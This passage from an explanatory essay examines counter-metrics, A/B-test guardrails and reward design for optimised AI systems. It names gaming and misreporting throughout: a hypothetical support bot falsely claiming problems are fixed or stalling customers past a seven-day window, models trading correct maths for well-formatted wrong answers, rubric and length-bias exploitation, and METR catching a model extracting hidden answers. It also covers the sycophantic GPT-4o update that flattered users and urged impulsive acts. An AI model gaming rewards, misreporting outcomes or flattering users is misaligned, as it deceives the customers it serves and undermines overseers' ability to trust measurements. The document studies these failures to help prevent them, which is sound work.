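The third condition would block the last result in the table above, where the harm was real but within the threshold. So in a very large experiment, the rule becomes "no detectable harm", whatever the threshold. This is cautious, but a small harm may block a change tested on many users when it wouldn't block the same change tested on few.

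The fourth condition includes checking that the two groups have the planned sizes, because without this check every other comparison in the experiment could be wrong. *Alerting in Microsoft's Experimentation Platform* describes a bug that gave some users duplicate device IDs in 2020. A later experiment read the old IDs for one group and the corrected ones for the other, which made one group larger than planned. An alert on the group sizes led the team to the problem.

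Most Spotify experiments have only a few guardrail metrics. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) analyses 1,296 recent experiments and reports a median of four and a mean of 5.7. With four, the formula requires 96% power on each test. Schultzberg reports in *Are Optimal Multiple Testing Corrections Optimal for You?* that even with a simpler rule using only the first two conditions, 23% of the comparisons in these experiments would have led to a launch.

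Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because of secondary (guardrail) metrics, such as crashes or retention, and that no offline evaluation had flagged these problems. If so, tests on real users find many problems that tests before launch miss. But Spotify sells its experimentation software, and some of the rollbacks may have been responses to false alarms.

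False alarms are a much larger problem at Microsoft. *p-Values for Your p-Values* says that the company's platform computes dozens, hundreds or sometimes thousands of metrics per experiment, and that it calculated over 15 billion p-values in July 2020 alone. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the change had no effect.) If none of the changes had any effect, a 5% significance level would still have produced about 750 million false alarms that month.

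Microsoft therefore raises an alarm only if a metric has significantly left an allowed range. On Bing, one alert requires a significant fall of 5% or more in the rate at which people click on a page. The platform also limits the expected share of its alarms that are false, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It sorts alarms into three levels of severity and shuts some experiments down automatically. The alarms work well for catching serious bugs within hours or days, but they can't show that a change is safe, because a metric can fall by slightly more than the allowed amount without setting one off, especially in a small experiment.

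According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), Airbnb sends a change to the affected teams for review if a metric falls by more than a threshold t, or if the experiment is too small to measure the metric precisely. InfoQ gives the example of requiring a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) below 0.8t. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant fall also leads to a review.

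At the largest error this allows, a change that truly worsens the metric by exactly t would avoid review half the time, and one that worsens it by 2t would avoid review 11% of the time. A pass-only test would be much stricter but would need a larger experiment. The system flags about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stops about five of them after review. The other 20 may have been false alarms, or the teams may have decided that the harm was worth it. The figures don't show how many were false alarms, which matters when deciding whether the thresholds are too tight.

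### Where to put the threshold

Managers can use statistics to test whether a change has crossed a threshold, but not to decide where the threshold should be. Microsoft sets its thresholds using product knowledge, rules of thumb and past data. It may ignore a two-millisecond delay in loading a page, even if the delay is highly statistically significant, but raise an alarm over a 0.1% change in a key reliability measure.

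The managers can start by working out how many people the threshold affects. At 100,000 tickets a month, raising the closure rate from 40% to 70% would save the agents 30,000 tickets. A one-point rise in repeat contacts would mean 1,000 more customers have to write again. The managers may think this is an acceptable trade-off, but they should ask some customers too.

For a severe harm, the managers may want to allow no increase at all. But a pass-only test can't use a threshold of zero, because a harmless bot would then pass only 5% of the time, no matter how many customers took part. The managers have to either name a small increase they would tolerate or rely on an alarm test and accept that it may miss a real increase.

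Small harms can also add up over several launches. With 11,000 customers per group, a bot that raised repeat contacts by half a percentage point would pass about a third of the time. Each new version would be compared with the previous one, so ten such launches would take the rate from 10% to 15% without any breaking the rule. To prevent this, the managers can limit the total rise since the first launch or keep a small group of customers on the original bot.

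Spotify does something similar to check for slow effects. Schultzberg says in *When Proxy Metrics Break* that Spotify often leaves 10% of users on the old version for several weeks after an A/B test, so that it can measure outcomes such as six-week retention. He has seen teams raise a short-term metric by 20% and later find that the long-term metric had barely moved. The support desk could keep 10% of customers on the old bot to get an early estimate of how the new one affects cancellations.

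### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT. The update had done well in tests, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

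The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

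Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

None of the evaluations in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

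OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably not have changed the decision, because more users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model. The test tracked thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. A user who enjoys being agreed with may well give a thumbs-up and come back the next day, so the test could share the weakness of the reward it was supposed to check.

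A direct test of sycophancy might have been quite small. Suppose the old model agreed with 10% of users' mistaken claims and the new one with 20%. By the formula above, an alarm test with 80% power would need about 155 such claims per model. The real change may have been smaller or harder to score, but even several thousand questions take little work compared with withdrawing a model.

What OpenAI should have done about the testers' impressions is less clear. Experienced testers will probably find something odd in most new models, so few models would launch if every vague objection stopped a launch. A company could instead agree in advance that such an objection delays a launch until someone has worked out what felt wrong and measured it. At OpenAI, that might have turned the testers' concern about "tone and style" into a test of how much the model agreed with users.

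The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to give more weight to the testers' judgement. It promised to let problems in areas such as hallucination, deception and personality block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers, better offline evaluations and A/B tests, and announcements of even subtle updates. In its first statement, OpenAI had said it would put much more weight on users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

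The promise about blocking launches is probably the most important for future launch decisions, because it stops good A/B results from automatically outweighing everything else. But OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would be too much. Without a threshold, the people deciding on the next launch would have much the same argument as before, though with better evidence.

### When the counter-metrics hold steady

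OpenAI had no counter-metric for what went wrong. A sensible counter-metric can also stay steady while the change alters what that metric measures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible case at a software company with several hundred engineers.

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

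The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of this rise was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46, though developers chose when to start using the tools.

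There was little sign of gaming. Developers could have raised the number of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of new features and bug fixes also rose, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how valuable the extra code was.

Two natural counter-metrics for quality are the share of pull requests that developers merge and the share that undo earlier changes (reverts). The share of reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. The merge rate went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%. AI may not be the cause, since pull requests labelled as AI-written were merged about as often as others by the same author in the same month. Still, only a threshold set in advance could settle whether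 a six-point fall is acceptable.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled, and the company coped largely by using AI to review them.

This makes the merge rate hard to interpret. When humans checked nearly every pull request, a merge meant that a colleague had probably looked at the code and found it acceptable. If an automated reviewer is more lenient, the merge rate can hold steady while the code gets worse. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but they count only faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change.

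Losing human review may do no harm. Automated reviewers may find faults as well as people do, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But reverts and quick fixes would not reveal slower problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The researchers recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review. Spending is another counter-metric here, since the cost of the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

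The company's study can't show whether the extra pull requests led to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined this question in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

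| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to do much of the later work, such as reviewing code and preparing releases, and more code is of little use without more of that work. A firm would report an increase of 180% if its target were commits, but 30% if its target were releases. The figures can differ this much without any gaming or side effects, because releases are closer to the goal than commits are. It is therefore worth tracking at least one measure that is closer to the goal than the target is.

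Even the number of releases may be too far removed from the intended outcome. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

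If AI leads to more launches, each company will have to make more decisions about thresholds. Spotify gives the example of a team that goes from ten new features a quarter to 40. If half of all features make the product worse, the team now has 20 bad ones to catch instead of five, and it needs enough users to test all 40. That fourfold rise is hypothetical, and much larger than the 30% increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues found.

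## Deciding whether to train on a counter-metric or only watch it

If a new bot exceeds the limit on repeat contacts, the managers can reject it and train another. They could also subtract points for repeat contacts during training, so that the bot learns to avoid them. This restrains the bot directly, but it also makes repeat contacts part of the target, which the bot can then learn to game. For example, it might learn to tell customers that a fix takes eight days to work, so that few of them would write again within the seven days that the company counts.

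The managers have four main options. In the table, T is the share of tickets closed and C is the share of repeat contacts, both in percentage points.

| Arrangement | What training does |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximises T − λC, where the weight λ is the price of a repeat contact |
| Hard constraint | Maximises T while keeping C at or below a limit c |
| Group of reward models | Maximises a combined score from several reward models, such as the lowest |
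| Held-out metric | Maximises T alone, while people measure C and decide what to do about it |

A *held-out metric* is a counter-metric that the company measures but never trains on.

### Adding up the rewards

Suppose the bot can learn either a cautious style, which closes 50% of tickets and leads to 10% repeat contacts, or a brisk style, which closes 70% and leads to 12%. If λ is 5, the cautious style scores 50 − 50 = 0 and the brisk one scores 70 − 60 = 10, so training favours the brisk style, which breaks the 11% limit. If λ is 20, the cautious style scores higher. The managers have to choose λ before they know what styles the bot could learn. Adding a reward can also weaken existing rewards, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update.

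A weighted sum of rewards can go wrong even when each reward is sensible, as Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on maths problems, with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Format and length are much easier to learn than maths. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%. The model had switched to short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which score 2. A correct answer with the same format and length would have scored 3, but the model now wrote so few that training had little to reinforce.

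Training with equal reward weights lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 56% to 38%. The same rewards roughly doubled a weaker model's accuracy, from 8% to 16%, so equal weights don't always do harm. Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, giving more to any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. With this method, Qwen's accuracy rose to 61%, although it followed the format less often (70% of the time, against 94% with fixed weights). The model trained with fixed weights would still have scored higher on a plain average of accuracy, format and length, 75 to 67, despite being worse at maths.

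### Setting a limit instead of a price

With a hard constraint, the managers choose the limit c and training works out the price. A common method maximises

T − λ(C − c)

and changes λ as it goes, raising it while C is above the limit and lowering it, to no less than zero, while C is below.

This can achieve things that a fixed λ can't. If the bot used each of its two styles on half the tickets, it would close 60% of them with exactly 11% repeat contacts. But the brisk style scores higher on every ticket when λ is below 10, and the cautious style does when λ is above 10. At exactly 10, both styles and every mixture of them score −50, so nothing pushes the bot towards an equal split. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired behaviour.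 Standard methods that adjust λ can fail there too. The paper's solution is to give the system the current value of λ as an input, so that it can change its behaviour as λ changes.

If closing more tickets usually means more repeat contacts, training will tend to push repeat contacts up to whatever limit is set. Managers who hoped for 10% but set the limit at 11% because they would tolerate it will get 11%. It is therefore sensible to train with a stricter limit than the one used to decide whether to launch.

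Developers often build a reward from several simpler ones that each measure one aspect of quality, and each of these is a useful guide only up to a point. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) puts the limits on these component rewards instead. It uses constraints to stop each one from going past the point where it stops being a useful guide, and sets the weights with the method above. This improved performance on the paper's evaluation. At the support desk, the equivalent might be to stop rewarding closures above 60% if further closures were mostly false.

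These points are hard to find. Moskovitz and colleagues found that they shift considerably depending on how the components correlate, so testing each component by itself could give the wrong limits. They also offer a method that searches for the points during a single training run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which adapted the approach to a single reward model, first trained without any restraint and compared the results with a gold model's scores. Both methods need a better measure of quality than the reward itself. If the company had one that was practical to use in training, it would probably train on that instead.

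### Asking several reward models

A group of reward models, or *ensemble*, is meant to stop training from exploiting the mistakes of any one model. Suppose five reward models grade two replies to a customer who can't log in:

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim that the problem is fixed | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| A correct but tedious fix | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

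The mean ranks the false claim higher because four models overrate it. The other two rules rank the real fix higher because they penalise any reply that gets a low score from even one model.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which the true score eventually fell as the proxy score rose, but used open models and five proxy reward models instead of one. The five were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

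With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when some training labels were flipped. Using the ensemble's lowest score, or subtracting the variance from its mean score, prevented over-optimisation. Using the mean alone still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods only reduced over-optimisation, and preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

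Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, partly because they used data from human raters and looked at what the trained models wrote. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining, like Coste's. Separate pretraining worked better. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, the chosen summaries beat ordinary ones 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model.

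But the reward models in the ensemble all shared some mistakes, which disagreement between them can't reveal. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data, but in about 50% of answers after training against the ensemble. On another task, summaries doubled in length. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues think that training pushes answers so far from the original data that all the reward models score them wrongly in the same way.

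Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxy metrics could weaken Goodhart's law, but they leave this for future work. The experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how different the metrics' errors are. Combining five reward models trained on the same raters' grades may correct for their random errors, but it won't reveal that agents are resigning, because resignations don't affect the grades.

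### Keeping a metric out of training

A held-out metric doesn't restrain the bot until someone acts on it, but the bot can't learn to game it directly during training. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide the monitored behaviour rather than stop it.

Eisenstein and colleagues describe an early example of a held-out metric from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to train the chatbot and the other only to measure it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the chatbot moved further from where it had started. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check with language models as judges. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. The warning sign is a change in the gap between their scores, so a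 judge that is always too generous by the same amount doesn't affect the check.

The held-out metric's errors should differ from the target's. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained models with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2.

A held-out metric also becomes less reliable the more often people test against it. Suppose a bot that raises repeat contacts by the full one point has a 5% chance of passing the launch test by luck. If the managers retrain and test ten equally bad bots, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The risk is greater with a fixed set of test questions, because the engineers will read the failures and adjust the training to fix them. The final decision should be based on questions that nobody has used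 before.

### Training on written rubrics

Many developers now put a whole list of requirements into the reward. They write a *rubric* for each question, a list of criteria with weights, and a language model called the verifier decides which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* as

reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights)

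with every weight counted as positive. Suppose a rubric for an invoice question gives 5 points for the right tax rate, 3 for naming the correct screen and 2 for not promising a refund. A reply with the right rate, no screen and no promise scores 7/10.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics to provide a held-out metric. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, among the criteria that the verifier had newly started to mark as met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Typical mistakes were accepting answers that met half of a two-part requirement or mentioned the topic without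 making the required claim. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, although the training reward was still rising.

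A stronger verifier did not fix the flaws in the rubric. The three judges preferred the model trained with the strong verifier to the original on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but they preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it can mislead or ramble.

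The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, an outside test they had not used in training. The model with the strong verifier kept improving on it until the end of training. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight rewards including things, so it was a poor check for this failure despite being held out.

These results come from one training run per setting, with language models rather than doctors as the final judges. The link between lopsided rubrics and worse answers is only a correlation. Still, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists similar problems, including flattery, self-praise and long-windedness, as known results of rubric training, and says that changing the rubrics during training or adding negative criteria can help.

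### Correcting a score for length

When people know about a bias in the target, they can try to remove it from the score instead of adding a counter-metric. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for AlpacaEval, a popular chatbot benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with a baseline model's, and the score is how often the chatbot wins. The benchmark's designers knew that the judge favoured long answers, but did not correct for this because human raters had a similar bias. After developers began competing on the leaderboard, the bias proved easy to exploit. The baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

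The correction fits a statistical model to the judge's choices:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + request)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The three terms stand for the chatbot's quality, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the request. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though that gain could be chance (p = 0.07).

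The correction created a new way to game the score. A developer could cut off all of a chatbot's answers after a few characters, except the ones that were already good and about as long as the baseline's. The statistical model would then attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues raised a score from 3.7 to 25.9 this way, and a safeguard they added only reduced it to 12.2. Changes in length that aren't meant to game the score also still affect it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for longer or shorter answers.

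It is less clear whether other biases took the place of length. Dubois and colleagues mention that judges also favour lists and their own writing, but did not correct for either. They did check that three different judges ranked five models in the same order. But the models in their study came out before the corrected score did, so nobody had yet optimised for it. The nearest evidence comes from training, where correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation, as an earlier section described. One would expect this if training had moved on to other shortcuts.

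### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave a general reason to expect this, which he called the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose the managers find the bot telling customers that unsolved problems are fixed, and they add a penalty for repeat contacts within seven days. The argument has five premises:

1. The reward ranks some unwanted strategy above honest work. A false claim closes a ticket just as well as a real fix, and is easier.
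2. A penalty lowers the score of the strategies it covers but leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, including whatever made the unwanted strategy pay.
3. There are so many possible strategies that one very like the old one escapes the penalty and scores almost as well. Telling customers to wait eight days is an example.
4. The optimiser is powerful enough to find it.
5. The new strategy is harmful for the same reason as the old one.

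If all five conditions hold, the penalty replaces one harmful strategy with another. Repeating the process may make matters worse, because each round removes the strategy that people knew how to detect.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A company only has to block the shortcuts that score higher than doing the task. Suppose solving a ticket honestly is worth 60 points after allowing for how hard it is to learn, and four shortcuts are worth 90, 80, 70 and 50. Once the managers penalise the first three heavily enough, honest work scores highest, even though the fourth is still available. With enough patches, every remaining shortcut might score lower than honest work.

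This is more plausible for easy tickets than for hard ones. If the bot can't solve a problem, honest work gets no reward, so any shortcut that gets some will score higher. The managers can change this by rewarding the bot for handing such tickets to a human. A more capable bot might help because it can solve more tickets, but it will also be better at finding shortcuts, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests.

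The rubric experiments give each side some support. With a strong verifier, false credits did not become more common during training, so closing loopholes can work for what a rubric covers. But the answers got worse in ways that the rubrics barely covered. A patch that measures the outcome is therefore more useful than several that each forbid one trick. If the company phoned customers until it knew whether their problems were solved, it would catch both the original false claim and the eight-day excuse.

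### What speaks for each arrangement

A weighted sum is the simplest method to use, and it makes sense when the harm is frequent, easy to measure and has a known cost in money. The managers could subtract the cost of each refund from the reward. They would need to check separately that the bot still gives customers the refunds they are owed, since refusing those refunds would also raise the score.

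A hard constraint is better when the managers know how much harm they will accept but can't put a value on it, as with repeat contacts. The bot may learn to delay those contacts, so the phone survey should stay out of training.

An ensemble is useful when the reward comes from a learned model, especially if the company can afford to pretrain each member separately. It makes the target more reliable, but it doesn't replace the counter-metrics.

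Holding a metric out makes most sense for severe harms and for broad checks such as the accountant's monthly sample of replies, where an accurate measurement matters more than a small improvement. However, the company may pay for a whole training run before discovering that the bot is unusable. For some harms, it can train on one set of examples and hold out another. One group of staff could write invented reports of stolen accounts for training, and another group, who haven't seen those, could write the reports for the launch test. If the bot does well on the first set and badly on the second, it has learned to recognise the training reports rather than theft.

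## Why lists leave out effects that matter

Before managers can train on a counter-metric or just watch it, someone has to think of it. None of the twelve on the support desk's list would directly show that the engineers now hear about software faults much later. The omission may have been bad luck, but there is an argument that every such list will leave out something that matters.

The argument is that people draw up a list from situations they have seen or can imagine, and optimisation then moves the system into situations they have neither seen nor imagined. They also underestimate how much is missing, so they stop looking too soon. Even a list that covers every individual change can miss harm that several changes cause together, or harm that begins when people use the system in new ways after its release.

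### Lists come from experience

The geographer Robert Kates reported in 1962 that people living on flood plains seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from recent floods. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes his explanation, the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

A company can learn from other people's incident reports, but these are a skewed sample. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that examined two American newspapers for alternate months of one year. Diabetes killed about twice as many Americans as homicide did, yet the two papers together reported 486 deaths from homicide and one from diabetes. Lay people estimated that homicide killed nearly four times as many people as diabetes, though the papers may have shaped these opinions or merely reflected them. Collections of AI incidents probably favour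 dramatic cases in the same way.

People can imagine some harms before they happen, but others are much harder to foresee. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described a hypothetical cleaning robot that games its reward, a decade before METR caught a language model extracting hidden answers. By contrast, the pesticide DDT came into widespread use before scientists had considered the side effects for which it later became notorious.

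### The search covers more than anyone imagined

Yudkowsky coined the term *unforeseen maximum* for a common mistake in choosing a target. Someone proposes a target because the best way they can think of to raise it would have good results. The optimiser then finds a way to raise it further, which they had not thought of and would not have wanted.

In a 2009 talk, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should try to keep getting better at compressing its observations, which he expected to lead it to science and art. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could do better by building a device that encrypts a long string of ones and then reveals the key. The string looks random until the key makes it trivial to compress, and the device can repeat this forever.

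The support desk's managers can check for side effects only in strategies they have thought of, but the bot could learn others. If the managers haven't thought of any of the highest-scoring strategies, the bot could score higher with one they missed, and they have checked the wrong strategy for side effects.

The better strategy may still be harmless. Chess programs win with moves that no human player had considered, and nobody minds, because people only want them to win. Training also may not find the strategy, depending on the optimisation pressure. Suppose the untrained bot uses some trick in one reply out of 10,000, and the trick always gets the top score. A tester who reads 200 replies has a 2% chance of seeing it. If the bot drafts ten replies to each question and sends the highest-scoring one, customers will get the trick 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 drafts they will get it 10% of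 the time, and with 10,000 drafts 63% of the time.

So a list based on watching the original bot may be adequate for light optimisation but very poor for heavy optimisation. Effects missing from the list can also appear without heavy optimisation. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, without any search for a higher reward.

### What people do when part of a list is missing

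If people knew roughly how much their lists left out, they could allow for it. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people know this. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, to show why a car might not start. Its six main branches covered the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, with specific causes listed under each. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems".

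One group of students saw the whole tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. Everyone estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see. The instructions warned them that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who noticed that the ignition system was missing, for example, should have added ignition failures to "all other problems". The last column of the table shows what that branch would have received if the groups with pruned trees had fully allowed for the missing branches. The researchers later repeated the test with mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

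| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, whole tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or other engine problems | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, whole tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

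The students mostly attributed the missing failures to the branches they could see. A support manager who made the same mistake as the first pruned group would think the list covered 86% of the problems when it covered 53%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, so a short list can make the whole system look safer.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics did somewhat better. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same pruned tree moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, so the difference may be partly chance. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than those who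 knew less, though even the more knowledgeable people failed to adjust completely.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) compared three explanations. People may fail to recall causes that nobody has shown them, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The experiment supported the first explanation, supported the second where categories were ambiguous, and found no sign of the third.

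*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers a different account, based on five studies. People start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, so "all other problems" would grow a little even if nobody thought about what was missing. This bias shrank with knowledge of the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. The two accounts are compatible, and under either one a team will give too little weight to a row marked "anything else".

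One later finding is awkward for anyone running a premortem. In the 2000 study, people who came up with more causes gave a *smaller* share to "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer. Thinking of many causes was harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. A premortem continues until nobody has any reasons left. The silence at the end may feel like proof that the list is complete, when all it shows is that the people in the room are tired or out of ideas. (In the study, perceived difficulty mainly swayed people who knew little about the subject.)

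The car experiments provide only limited evidence about counter-metrics. The researchers compared groups with one another rather than with records of real breakdowns, so nobody knows which estimates were right. They asked for percentages, and people might have done better if asked to name the missing branches. Most importantly, any mechanic could have recalled the missing causes, which were well known. A harm that nobody has seen is presumably even easier to overlook, but the experiments did not test that.

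A company could estimate how many harms its list leaves out by having two teams draw up lists without talking to each other. Suppose one team names 20 harms, the other names 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's harms, which suggests that its 15 are about half of all the harms, or 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by trapping twice and counting how many animals they catch both times. For harms, the estimate will usually be too low, because colleagues tend to think of the same things and neither team can list a harm that no one at the company could have thought of.

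### Harmless pieces

A list usually has one row for each outcome, and reviewers check the rows one at a time. An experiment by Owain Evans and his team shows how this method can fail.

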